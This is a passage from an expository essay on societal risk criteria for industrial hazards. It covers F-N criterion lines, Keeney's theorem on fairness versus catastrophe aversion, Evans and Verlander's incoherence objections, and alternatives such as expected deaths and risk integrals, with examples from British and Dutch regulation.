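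A dispute in California shows how officials may respond when the public doesn't trust an estimate. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan for a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard. Consultants found the site very safe but wrote that the worst credible accident, an extremely unlikely series of events, could kill up to 70,000 people. After a political debate that focused on the 70,000 figure, the authorities required a site remote from any city, which excluded Oxnard.

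Extending the British benchmark to 70,000 deaths at slope −1 would allow such an accident once in 7 million years, while the Dutch line would allow it once in about 5 trillion years. The Californian decision resembled neither rule, because it depended on the size of the accident and hardly at all on its frequency. A company that met a steep criterion line would probably have lost the same argument.

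Linnerooth-Buyer defends the public's right to make such decisions. We respect shoppers' choices of toothpaste or car without checking whether they are consistent. Experts' estimates contain biases and hidden assumptions too, and the probability of an accident may not be what worries people most. These are good reasons to give the residents of Oxnard a say in where the terminal goes, but they don't support any particular exponent, because residents can consider the need for the terminal, its owners and the alternatives, none of which appear on an F-N graph.

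### Keeney's theorem

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney raised a different kind of objection in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), which proves that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

Suppose that two people have independent chances p and q of dying from some hazard. The chance that both die is pq, and the chance that exactly one dies is p + q − 2pq. Let u(1) be the disutility of one death and u(2) the disutility of two, with no disutility if nobody dies. The expected disutility is

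(p + q − 2pq) × u(1) + pq × u(2)

which is the same as

(p + q) × u(1) + pq × [u(2) − 2u(1)]

If the sum p + q is fixed, the expected number of deaths and the first term are constant, so only pq can vary. It is largest when p and q are equal, and zero when one of them is zero. Anyone who thinks two deaths together are worse than two separate deaths has u(2) greater than 2u(1), which makes the bracket positive, so they want pq to be as small as possible. They therefore prefer to put the whole risk on one person.

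The next table shows the expected disutility when the two chances add up to 0.2, for exponents of 1, 2 and 0.84 (Rheinberger's road estimate).

| Chances of the two people | Chance that both die | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.1979 |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.1984 |
| 0.20 and 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2000 |

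With an exponent of 2, the best option is to have one person bear all the risk. With an exponent of 1, all three options are equally good, which is why Keeney says that ranking options by expected deaths does not promote fairness. Only someone with an exponent below 1 prefers to share the risk equally.

This result may also explain why survey respondents who chose the fairer option, such as equal shares of a scarce serum, seemed to prefer catastrophes. Max Hammerton and colleagues wrote up their 1982 survey about sacrificing one person as a reply to Keeney.

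The next table shows how much a scale-averse regulator would have to give up to be fair. It extends Linnerooth-Buyer's version of the problem, with 1,000 people and one expected death in every row. The last column is the expected disutility with an exponent of 2.

| Risk to the 1,000 people | Highest chance for any one person | Expected squared deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two people have an even chance of dying, and the rest have none | 1 in 2 | 1.5 |
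| Everyone has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 10% chance that everyone faces a separate 1 in 100 chance | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

Many people would rank the separate 1 in 1,000 chances best and the two unlucky people worst. By Keeney's theorem, nobody who judges only by the disutility of the number of deaths can hold this ranking consistently. But the two options in the theorem differ by only half a point, while separate chances and a common disaster differ by 998. A regulator who cared even slightly about fairness for its own sake could therefore share the risk equally and still be strongly averse to common disasters.

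Keeney counts all the deaths from a hazard, including independent ones, which an F-N curve records as separate accidents. The first two rows of the table would have the same F-N curve, apart from the rare coincidence, so a line of slope −2 wouldn't distinguish them. The theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who defends a steep slope by saying that a high total is bad in itself, but it isn't a direct objection to the slope.

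### When the risks are connected

Disasters rarely involve independent risks, since one explosion can kill everybody in a street. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend Keeney's result to such cases. The chance that two people both die is then

pq + ρ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

where ρ is the correlation between their risks. Making p and q more equal raises the first term, but the total also depends on what happens to ρ.

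In their example, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance, independently, so both die with probability 1/8. A change of policy gives each of them a 3 in 8 chance. If their risks remain independent, the chance that both die rises slightly, to 9/64, as Keeney's theorem requires. If either both die or neither does, it rises to 3/8. If they can never die together, it falls to zero, and the new policy is both fairer and less catastrophic. If the correlation between their deaths is about −0.07, the number of deaths has the same probability distribution as before.

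Bernard and colleagues prove that the conflict remains whenever the fairer policy leaves the correlation unchanged or raises it. Their example is a better navigation system for cars. It would make drivers' risks more equal by compensating for differences in skill, but a software fault could make all the cars crash on the same day.

Spreading a hazard out can share the risk more fairly and make the largest accident smaller without increasing expected deaths. Suppose a chlorine tank stands beside one of ten villages, each with 100 people, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone in that village. The operator replaces it with ten small tanks, one per village, each with the same chance of an accident that would kill ten of the 100 residents. The expected deaths remain 0.1 a year, but the highest individual risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the largest likely accident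 shrinks from 100 deaths to ten. This example suggests that the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues overstated the conflict when they wrote that society can achieve only one of three goals: minimising deaths, sharing risk fairly and avoiding catastrophes.

Keeney's conclusion about independent risks is fragile with more than two people, because risks can be uncorrelated in every pair and still not be independent. Bernard and colleagues construct a case with three people in which a fairer split of the risk raises the variance of the death toll from 0.625 to 0.75 but lowers the chance that all three die from 1 in 8 to zero. A regulator who fears the variance would disagree about that split with one who fears the worst case.

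### Replies to Keeney

The simplest reply is to address fairness with a separate limit on each person's risk, as British regulators already do alongside their benchmark for large accidents. In the two-person table, capping each person's risk at 0.15 would rule out putting the whole risk on one person. This would limit the unfairness, but someone with an exponent of 2 would still prefer risks of 0.15 and 0.05 to equal shares.

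Another reply is to judge people's chances as well as the outcomes. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the fairness of the process, meaning how the chances are divided beforehand, from the fairness of who actually dies. Rakesh Sarin's *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (1985) proposes measures of both and combines them with the number of deaths to rank options. A simple score of this kind, for two people and an exponent of 2, is

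expected squared deaths + w × (p − q)²

where w is the weight on unequal chances. With p + q fixed, equal shares give the best score whenever w is greater than one half. With w = 1, the three splits in the two-person table score 0.220, 0.225 and 0.240, so equal shares win although the exponent is still 2.

A drawback of this score is that it is no longer an expected disutility of outcomes. Suppose one of two people must die, and an official can either toss a coin to decide which or simply name one of them. One person dies either way, so the two choices are equal under standard expected utility theory if it counts only deaths, but the coin toss gets the better score. Many people would also prefer the coin toss. Others think that fairness beforehand is no comfort to the person who loses, and *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) calls fairness beforehand the more controversial kind. The same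 article suggests taking past inequality into account, which would matter for a town that already has several refineries nearby.

Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six principles of fairness for a society of two people and identified the largest compatible sets. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, did similar work on comparing whole distributions of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich found a related trade-off among formulas for social welfare. Formulas that use only each person's expected welfare are always neutral about catastrophes. Some formulas that use final outcomes can be averse to catastrophes, but they do not account for unfairness in people's chances.

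Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a formula of the second type. Suppose each of two people has a welfare of 1 if alive and 0 if dead, and a parameter ε measures aversion to catastrophes. A coin toss that decides whether both live or both die scores 1 − ε/2. A toss that decides which of the two dies scores 1, so it ranks higher when ε is positive. But naming the victim in advance also scores 1, so the formula does not account for the unfairness of doing so.

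Formulas like this also make the value of saving one person depend on how many others die. If a government squared the total number of deaths in a year, one more death would add 1 to the score in a country with no other deaths, and 7,001 in a country where 3,500 people die on the roads. A death at a chlorine plant would then count thousands of times more because of unrelated road deaths. Squaring the deaths in each accident separately avoids this, but then the regulator has to decide which deaths belong to the same accident.

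Lathrop thought that political bargaining might be the only proper way to deal with fairness, and that replacing bargaining with a model could be inappropriate. His view fits the Oxnard case, although bargaining tends to favour communities that are rich or well organised.

### Hansson's objection to averages

Keeney's theorem assumes that a rational person judges a risk by its average outcome, weighted by probability. Linnerooth-Buyer rejects this assumption because it excludes any concern about who imposes the risk and how. She cites evidence that many people keep breaking the rules of expected utility theory after hearing their supposed mistakes explained, which suggests that they disagree with the theory rather than misunderstand it.

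Hansson goes further, and lists the use of probability-weighted averages among his seven myths. Every risk involves people who take it, run it or impose it on others, so whether it is acceptable depends on consent, intentions and who benefits, as well as on probabilities and outcomes. He gives the example of a polluting factory whose benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all of the harm and get only a small share of the benefits, and comparing the totals hides this.

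His objection applies to both sides of the dispute about slopes, because expected deaths and expected disutility with an exponent of 2 are both probability-weighted averages. If a company exposes a village to a toxic gas without asking, the villagers have the same complaint whichever exponent the regulator uses.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that, barring exceptional cases, this right should be overridden only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. An official would have to justify the risk to each exposed person, and could not simply say that it is small compared with the benefit to the country. But almost every road, factory and power station puts at risk somebody who gains little from it. Read strictly, the rule would let one such person block a project that thousands of people need, unless the builders made it worthwhile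 for that person too.

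## How can an F-N line contradict itself?

Hansson's objection to averages applies to any rule that adds up harm, but in 1997 Evans and Verlander criticised the F-N test itself. Even if everyone agreed on how much worse a large accident is than a small one, and on how high the line should be, two engineers could apply that line to the same accidents and reach opposite verdicts because one counted two neighbouring plants as one site and the other counted them separately.

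### A verdict that rests on one point

The argument uses the intolerability measure v, the largest value of F(n) / C(n). Evans and Høj, who restated the 1997 paper, describe v as the factor by which the criterion line must move up or down the graph, keeping its slope, to just touch the top of the F-N curve. A site with a v of 2 would pass only if the regulator doubled every limit, while one with a v of 0.5 would still pass if the regulator halved them.

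A regulator choosing among several designs would then take the one with the lowest v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because it minimises a maximum. The maximum here is taken over accident sizes, and a small accident can determine it, as the three-death fire did at the invented chemical site. Minimax therefore does not necessarily mean caution about the worst accident.

Evans and Verlander object that a rule of this kind can lead to unreasonable choices because it leaves out information that matters to the decision. Høj's two sites, for example, score the same although one has 7.5 times the expected deaths of the other. For another example, suppose the operator of the invented site can afford only one improvement, and the line is 0.01 / n.

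| Improvement | v | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0 |
| Eliminate the gas release | 0.66 | 0.004 |
| Make the fire 10% less frequent | 0.61 | 0.0006 |

Eliminating the gas release would prevent almost seven times as many deaths as eliminating the fire. Yet eliminating the fire improves v more, because v depends on F at three deaths, and the gas release accounts for less than 1% of that.

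A defender of the test could say that v is only for passing or failing a site and that nobody should rank anything by it. But people do. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy, ranks the country's dike rings, which are areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. For each ring, the analysts found the line of slope −2 that just touches the F-N curve, which is the same calculation as v. IJsselmonde came first, with a line of 150 / n², and South Holland second, with 103 / n². (The Dutch line for a chemical site is 0.001 / n², although a dike ring has far more people in it.)

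That ranking is more reliable than it looks, but only because the analysts simplified the curves. They lacked detailed studies of most rings, so they estimated only the chance of a flood and the average death toll for each, and assumed that every curve had the same exponential shape. When all the curves have the same shape, ranking by v at slope −2 gives the same order as ranking by expected squared deaths. Chemical sites have curves of many shapes, so the two rankings can differ for them.

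### Two sites that fail apart and pass together

Evans and Verlander considered their other objection more serious. They call the F-N test incoherent. In decision theory, a rule is incoherent if it gives conflicting results when someone describes or groups the same choice differently.

To be consistent, a regulator who finds each of two systems tolerable alone must also find them tolerable together, and likewise if each is intolerable. If each system is exactly at its own limit, the two together must be exactly at the limit for the pair.

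For this to make sense, the pair needs a limit of its own. With a limit on expected deaths, it is easy to find: if one plant may cause one expected death a year and so may the other, the pair may cause two. The same reasoning works for a criterion line. The frequencies of separate accidents add up, so the pair's curve is F1(n) + F2(n). Suppose each plant's curve runs exactly along its own line, at every accident size. The pair's curve then runs along the sum of the two lines, and since the pair has to be just tolerable, that sum must be its limit:

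C(n) = C1(n) + C2(n)

One counterexample is enough for the proof. Evans and Høj give one in which each plant's criterion line is 1 / n. One plant has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing ten people, and the other has 0.01 a year, each killing 100, so both have a v of 1. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill ten or more. The summed line, 2 / n, allows 0.2, so the pair's v is 0.55 when it should be 1.

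| | Ten-death plant | Hundred-death plant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion line | 1 / n | 1 / n | 2 / n |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| v if every accident is 1.5 times as frequent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.825 |
| Expected deaths, as a multiple of a limit of 1 a year per plant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, if every accident is 1.5 times as frequent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The frequencies are far too high for real plants, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Dividing both the frequencies and the line by 100 gives the British line, 0.01 / n, and leaves every score unchanged.

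The pair scores 0.55 where 1 is expected, but it passes either way. The inaccuracy matters once the frequencies rise by half, because each plant then has a v of 1.5 and fails, while the pair has a v of 0.825 and passes. The same two plants are therefore intolerable if an inspector reports on them separately, but tolerable as a complex if the inspector combines the reports and adds the limits.

This happens because each plant uses up its allowance at one accident size and leaves most of it unused elsewhere. The ten-death plant cannot have an accident that kills 100, so it uses none of its allowance for such accidents. When the lines are added, that allowance becomes available to the hundred-death plant. Similarly, the hundred-death plant uses only a tenth of its allowance at ten deaths, and the rest becomes available to the ten-death plant. If both plants had their worst point at the same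 number of deaths, there would be no spare allowance to share and the pair would have a v of exactly 1.

With summed lines, the only possible contradiction is that two plants fail separately but pass together. Two plants that pass separately always pass together, because if F1 is at or below C1 at every n, and F2 is at or below C2, then F1 + F2 is at or below C1 + C2. The more the accident sizes differ, the further each plant can exceed its limit while the pair still passes. If one plant's accidents killed ten people and the other's killed 1,000, each could be at 1.98 times its limit. With three plants whose accidents killed ten, 100 and 1,000 people, the factor would be 2.7.

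This cannot happen with a limit on expected deaths, expected squared deaths or any other expected disutility. These measures add up over accidents, so if two plants each exceed their limit, their combined total exceeds the sum of the limits. The F-N test instead uses the largest value, and the largest value of a sum can be much less than the sum of the largest values.

### Adding the same risk to both options

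Comparisons between designs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a town must accept one of two plants, both judged against the line 1 / n. Plant A would have 0.099 accidents a year, each killing ten people, and plant B would have 0.01 a year, each killing 100. Plant A is slightly better by v, at 0.99 against 1.0.

The town already has a fuel depot, which causes 0.09 accidents a year that kill ten people. The depot will stay whichever plant the town accepts. An analyst who includes it gets these results:

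| | v without the depot | v with the depot | Expected deaths without the depot | Expected deaths with the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| Plant B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

With the depot included, B is much better than A and passes while A fails, though neither plant has changed. The depot's accidents are the same size as A's, so they add to A's worst point. With B, they use up the spare allowance at ten deaths and bring the total just to the line, so v stays the same even though the expected deaths nearly double.

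Expected-utility theory rules out such reversals. Its independence condition requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a given chance of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

The example fits this condition if the depot and the new plant compete for one plot of land and a coin toss decides between them. If the depot wins, the town's choice of A or B as the plant makes no difference. If the plant wins, A is better by the regulator's score. So A should be the better choice before the toss. But v is 0.945 for the toss between A and the depot, and 0.5 for the toss between B and the depot.

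Not everyone accepts independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected-utility theory, and some rival theories drop independence because their supporters think a rational person may care about the overall spread of outcomes. A regulator could appeal to such a theory, but it would not explain this reversal. Someone who dreads large accidents would prefer A with or without the depot, because B can kill 100 people at once. Someone who counts only expected deaths would also prefer A in both cases, because it has 0.01 fewer expected deaths a year. It is hard to think of any attitude to accidents that would favour A when the depot is ignored and B when it is counted.

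### A steeper line has the same fault

The next table repeats the combination test at other slopes, because regulators who worry about the F-N test sometimes think the argument applies only to slope −1. In each row, the ten-death plant and the hundred-death plant each lie exactly on the line 1 / n^a, where −a is the slope, and the pair is tested against the line 2 / n^a.

| Slope | Ten-death accidents per year | Hundred-death accidents per year | v for the pair |
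|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| −1.5 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.516 |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.505 |

For this pair, v is (1 + 10^−a) / 2 at slope −a. At slope −2 it is 0.505, slightly further from 1 than at slope −1. The hundred-death accident must be rarer under a steeper line, so it adds less to the combined curve at ten deaths, while adding the lines still doubles the limit there.

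A flat line is the only straight line that passes the combination test. It limits how often fatal accidents happen, regardless of how many people they kill. It passes because every site's worst point is at one death.

Jongejan reached the same result in a different way. He imagined an official who judges a site by its expected disutility and finds it just acceptable. The official then draws an F-N line that the site's curve touches at each corner. In one of his examples, the site has a 0.01 chance a year of an accident that kills ten people and a 0.0001 chance of one that kills 100, so the line is at 0.0101 for ten or more deaths.

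Now suppose the operator removes the possibility of the larger accident. The site has become safer, so the official should be willing to accept more frequent ten-death accidents than before. An official who counts expected deaths would accept a chance of 0.011 a year, and one who counts squared deaths would accept 0.02. The line still has its limit at 0.0101. For that to be the right limit, the disutilities U(10) and U(100) would have to satisfy

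0.01 × U(10) + 0.0001 × U(100) = 0.0101 × U(10)

which is possible only if U(100) = U(10). An accident with 100 deaths would have to be no worse than one with ten, which Jongejan calls hardly realistic.

So the right limit at ten deaths depends on what other accidents the site can have, and a line fixed in advance cannot account for them. The mismatch is larger for the official who counts squared deaths. This is awkward for regulators with a steep line, who chose the slope because they care so much about large accidents.

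### Where does one system end?

A regulator might reply that nobody adds criterion lines together. The Dutch line, as TU Delft's textbook explains, applies to each facility, and it is the same for large and small ones. If every facility has the same line, the score of 0.55 does not arise.

But the two plants in the example then produce a contradiction in the other direction. Each has a v of 1 and passes. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill ten or more people, but the line 1 / n allows only 0.1, so the pair has a v of 1.1 and fails. The verdict therefore depends on where the boundary between systems is drawn. HSE counts one company's chemical plant at one location as a single installation, so a company that bought the plant next door could turn two passing sites into one that fails.

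A limit on expected disutility also has this problem if it is a fixed amount per site. Each of the two plants has one expected death a year and would pass a limit of one. The pair has two and fails by a factor of two, a much larger change than from 1 to 1.1. An official cannot work out how many allowances a company should have by adding up disutility.

Adding the allowances, so that the pair has a limit of two expected deaths a year, removes the contradiction completely for expected disutility. For the F-N test, it brings back the pair that fails when judged separately but passes when judged together. A regulator who uses an F-N line can therefore choose between the two contradictions but cannot avoid both.

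Adding the allowances has a drawback under either kind of limit. A plant at 1.5 times its limit could pass by merging with a harmless one that doesn't use its allowance. A regulator would want to restrict such mergers, although they don't break Evans and Verlander's consistency requirement, which covers only pairs that both pass or both fail.

The F-N test can give inconsistent verdicts even when the number of companies and the lines stay the same. Jongejan mentions an example from Evans and Verlander in which two airlines redistribute their activities and the verdicts change. With invented numbers, suppose one airline flies small aircraft and has 0.15 accidents a year that each kill ten people. The other flies large aircraft and has 0.015 a year that each kill 100. Against a line of 1/n, each airline's accident frequency is 1.5 times the limit, so both fail.

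The airlines now swap half their fleets. Each then has 0.075 accidents a year that kill ten and 0.0075 that kill 100, which gives each a v of 0.825, so both pass. The same aircraft still fly the same routes with the same chance of crashing, and each airline's expected deaths remain 1.5 a year. More generally, if two companies both exceed the same limit on expected disutility, no swap can bring both below it, because the total stays the same.

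### Splitting a site, sharing a budget

Companies could exploit a fixed line. Jongejan cites Stallen and colleagues, who pointed out in 1996 that dividing a large establishment into smaller legal entities might change whether it meets the criterion. For example, a site with three identical tanks and a v of 3 would become three companies, each with one tank and a v of 1.

The Netherlands once had a safeguard against this in its limit on individual risk. Each new company would be so close to the others that its exposure would almost certainly exceed the limit, and one of them would have had to close. Jongejan gives the firm Eurometaal as a case to consider. The government dropped the provision on neighbouring plants when it introduced a new safety decree in 2004.

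Another way to prevent splitting is to start from a limit for the whole country and divide it up. TU Delft's textbook derives a line for one site in this way. The national limit applies to the expected deaths per year plus k times their standard deviation, where k (here an index of risk aversion, not the base point of a line) has a proposed value of 3. The total must not exceed 100β, where β is a factor that is lower for risks people don't choose. For a line of slope −2 and N_A independent sites, the base point of each site's line is

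C = (100β / (k × √N_A))²

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the base point of the Dutch industrial line. Because C is proportional to 1 / N_A, the lines for the 1,000 sites add up to a national line of 1 / n². On this reading, the lines for separate sites are meant to be added, as Evans and Verlander assumed.

But the formula gives every site an equal share, whatever its size. A company that splits one site into two gets two shares of 0.001, although the national limit has not grown. To keep within that limit, the regulator would have to recalculate the line for every site.

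Jongejan suggests unequal shares instead. For the transport of dangerous goods by road, he found that a national line of 1.5 / n² just touches the Dutch F-N curve. He divided this line among six fictitious routes according to how much material each carried, adjusted for how hazardous it was. The busiest carried 36% of the total and got a line of 0.54 / n². A company that split such a route in two would also split its share, so it would gain nothing. Jongejan concedes that the method lacks scientific rigour and offers it to stimulate debate. The method also leaves the other contradiction in place, because several routes could each exceed their share while the national curve stayed below 1.5 / n², provided their worst accidents were of different sizes.

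### Pipelines, roads and dikes

A pipeline has no obvious edge, so regulators set limits for a length of it. The Dutch line for transport is 0.01 / n² per kilometre, ten times as high as the line for a fixed site. British guidance applies HSE's criteria for chemical sites to one kilometre of pipeline, based on the judgement that this length exposes the public to about as much risk as a medium-sized chemical site. A different judgement would move the whole line.

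The two countries also treat the kilometres differently. Dutch analysts look for the worst kilometre in each municipality. The British method takes the stretch that passes through a community, extends it at each end by the reach of the most severe accident, adds up all the accidents along it that could affect the community, and divides by its length. *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (Schork, Lutostansky and Auvil, 2012) uses a hypothetical six-kilometre stretch to show that some individual kilometres can be above the line while the average for the whole stretch is below it. If one kilometre were at three times the limit and the other five passed open fields, the average would be half the limit.

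Schork and colleagues, engineers at the industrial gas company Air Products, worry that averaging could hide a dangerous kilometre, especially on longer stretches. They mention guidance that recommends judging the risk to a community over 16 to 32 kilometres. They advise plotting the segments separately and comparing each with a limit for its own length.

Jongejan presents a case in which testing each kilometre separately gives a verdict he finds perverse. On one 25-kilometre route, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On another, one kilometre is at five times the limit and the rest have little risk. The first route passes the Dutch test and the second fails. But if the 24 quieter kilometres of the second route were each at a tenth of the limit, its total risk would be at most 7.4 times the limit for one kilometre, compared with 25 times for the first, so the rejected route would be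 safer from a national point of view.

A minister who wants the fewest disasters in the country would prefer to average the risk across kilometres, while a family living beside the worst kilometre would prefer to test each one. Both interests are legitimate. The F-N line provides no basis for choosing between them, but whether the criterion is met depends on that choice.

For floods, the boundary determines what counts as one accident. The North Sea flood of 1953 caused about 140 breaches in about ten of the areas that are now dike rings. If each ring has its own curve, such a storm counts as about ten smaller floods. The article on Dutch flood policy calls this simultaneous flooding cumulation and estimates its effect by assuming that all the rings in one river or coastal system flood together.

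How much this matters depends on the slope. Suppose ten identical rings are each exactly at their limit, and the limit for all ten together is the sum of their lines. If they flood on different occasions, v for the ten together is 1 at any slope. If one storm floods them all, a flood kills ten times as many people but happens a tenth as often, so v is still 1 at slope −1 but is 10 at slope −2.

This is consistent, since a scale-averse regulator ought to think one flood with 3,000 deaths worse than ten with 300. But a regulator who tests each ring on its own will never detect the large flood, the kind of accident the steep line is meant to prevent. At the time of the article, the Dutch proposal was to judge societal risk for each dike ring, partly because the existing standards and studies were organised that way. The article also describes the alternative of judging each of the country's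 five river and coastal systems as a whole, which would reveal cumulation.

### What the test gets right

If a system's boundaries and the line stay fixed, increasing the risk never improves the result of the F-N test. If one curve is at or below another at every number of deaths, its ratio to the line is never higher than the other's, so its largest ratio, v, cannot be higher either. A regulator can therefore rely on v when the curves don't cross. A measure that makes an accident rarer, or reduces the number of people it would kill, cannot raise v. This holds for a line of any slope and for a line that bends.

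The guarantee is limited because v may stay the same when the risk rises, as it did when the depot joined plant B. Expected disutility also ranks the lower curve first, provided that disutility increases with the number of deaths, and it is strictly lower for a curve that is lower somewhere and higher nowhere. The difficult choices are usually between curves that cross, such as those of one plant with frequent small accidents and another with rare large ones. The F-N test ranks such curves using a single point on each.

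Dividing by length removes even this guarantee. Schork and colleagues note that it is often hard to say where a community along a pipeline begins and ends. Suppose the analyst extends the stretch from six kilometres to 12, and there is almost nobody near the extra six. The total frequency of fatal accidents rises slightly, but dividing it by 12 instead of six cuts v roughly in half.

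## What could replace the line, and is there a case for keeping it?

The F-N test is inconsistent because its verdict depends only on the worst point of a site's F-N curve. Most proposed replacements sum some quantity over all the accidents, but they differ in which quantity they sum. The invented chemical site from earlier sections can serve as a test case for each. Its fire kills three people once in 500 years, its explosion kills 20 once in 5,000 years, and its gas release kills 200 once in 50,000 years.

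### A limit on expected deaths

The simplest replacement is to multiply each frequency by the number of deaths, add the results and compare the total with a limit. For the invented site the total is 0.014 expected deaths a year. Many analysts use "risk" to mean this expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents.

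HSE's guidance for inspectors of chemical sites included two scores, one for expected deaths and another that gave extra weight to large accidents. HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because recent research had questioned scale aversion.

HSE derived its limit from the line of slope −1 through its benchmark of 50 deaths. A site whose curve follows that line up to 1,000 deaths has 0.075 expected deaths a year, which HSE adopted as the limit. It took a lower threshold, below which it would normally ask for nothing beyond good practice, from a line 100 times lower. That threshold is 0.00052 expected deaths a year, which is 144 times lower than the limit. The figures fit if the analysts ended the upper line at 1,000 deaths and the lower one at 100. So although the rule has no slope, its values still depend on a judgement about how large an accident could be.

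The invented site falls between the two thresholds, at 19% of the upper one. Under HSE's scheme, its operator would have to show that further safety measures would cost far more than they were worth.

Converting the line into a limit on total expected deaths makes the rule much looser for some sites. A plant whose only accident would kill 50 people once in 1,000 years exceeds the 2001 benchmark by a factor of five, but its 0.05 expected deaths a year are within the limit of 0.075. HSE could have chosen a limit of 0.01 instead, which is the expected deaths a year of a one-accident site on the line. The plant would then fail, but so would the invented site, which passes the F-N test. No single total can reproduce the results of the F-N test, because sites on the line differ in their expected deaths by a factor of up to 7.5.

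In a comparison of measures that HSE was considering, O'Donnell says that the expected number of deaths is easy to understand but less informative than an F-N curve. An expected 0.014 deaths a year could mean 14 deaths once in 1,000 years or one death every 71 years.

Calculating expected deaths also requires less knowledge of what an accident would do. Jonkman's *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment* (2007) examines two kinds of uncertainty about how many people an accident would kill. The first is that people exposed to the same gas or flood react differently, and their deaths may or may not be correlated. The second is that the formula that converts a dose of gas or a depth of water into a chance of death may be wrong. Neither kind changes the expected number of deaths, but both change the standard deviation, so they can determine whether a site meets a limit of slope −2.

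Suppose the gas release exposes 2,000 people and kills 200 on average. The next table gives three possibilities.

| What the gas does | Expected deaths per release | Expected squared deaths per release |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a separate 10% chance of dying | 200 | 40,000 |
| Everyone's chance is either 5% or 15%, and nobody knows which | 200 | 50,000 |
| Either everyone dies (10% chance) or nobody does | 200 | 400,000 |

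A regulator needs to know which row is right if the rule counts squared deaths, but not if it limits expected deaths. When squared deaths are counted, an analyst who reports uncertainty about the toxicity of the gas makes the release look 25% worse than one who omits it.

A higher exponent also magnifies errors in the estimated number of deaths. Jonkman's method for predicting flood deaths came within a factor of two of the number of bodies recovered in the flooded parts of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Doubling every death estimate doubles expected deaths and quadruples expected squared deaths.

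### Weighting the deaths before adding them

A regulator who believes that large accidents deserve extra weight can still judge a system by a sum over all its possible accidents. Evans and Verlander recommended judging systems by expected disutility instead of criterion lines, and one such measure is the sum of frequency times N^a, with a greater than 1. A sum of this kind does not have the faults they found in the F-N test.

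HSE's risk integral was a sum of this kind with an exponent of 1.4. It gives each death in an accident that kills 10 people 2.5 times the weight of a death in an accident that kills one. The weight rises to 6.3 at 100 deaths and 16 at 1,000. A slope of −2 gives much more weight to large accidents, reaching 1,000 at 1,000 deaths.

For the invented site, the exponent determines which accident matters most. The table gives each accident's share of the total, rounded.

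| Accident | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (3 deaths) | 43% | 17% | 2% |
| Explosion (20 deaths) | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| Gas release (200 deaths) | 29% | 60% | 89% |

At an exponent of 1.4 the site's total is 0.056, about 11% of HSE's upper limit of about 0.5 for this score. The site's expected deaths were 19% of the corresponding limit, so the scale-averse score makes the site look safer, which seems backwards. This happens because HSE calculated both limits from a curve that runs up to 1,000 deaths, and the exponent gives a great deal of weight to accidents that kill between 200 and 1,000 people, which this site cannot have.

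Some engineers objected to F-N curves because an F-N curve is not a disutility function. I. L. Hirst replied to this objection in 1998. Jongejan cites Hirst for the now common interpretation in which N^a is the disutility of an accident with N deaths, the risk integral is the expected disutility, and the exponent a measures the degree of risk aversion.

Jongejan accepts the sum but, following the mathematician Tim Bedford, rejects the last part of that interpretation. Bedford's argument starts by counting accidents instead of deaths. Let one number stand for how many one-death accidents happen in a year, another for how many two-death accidents happen, and so on, each with its own disutility. If the disutilities of different sizes simply add up, and accidents are so rare that two of the same size almost never happen in one year, then only the disutility of a single accident of each size matters.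 The expected disutility becomes

f₁ × D(1) + f₂ × D(2) + f₃ × D(3) + …

where fₙ is the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths and D(n) is the disutility of one such accident. Setting D(n) equal to n^a gives the risk integral.

In this derivation, the exponent a compares one large accident with one small accident, both certain. It doesn't describe anyone's attitude to gambles. A person could think that one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 631 single deaths, which is what an exponent of 1.4 implies, and still be indifferent between one such accident for certain and an even chance of two or none. So a regulator with an exponent above 1 is scale-averse but not necessarily risk-averse, and an argument for risk aversion, such as the one for buying insurance, does not support an exponent above 1.

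The derivation assumes that the badness of a ten-death accident does not depend on how many smaller accidents have happened. Jongejan doubts this. People would probably find an explosion much harder to accept after several fires at the same plant in one year. The assumption is more plausible for the hypothetical site, where even the fire happens only once in 500 years.

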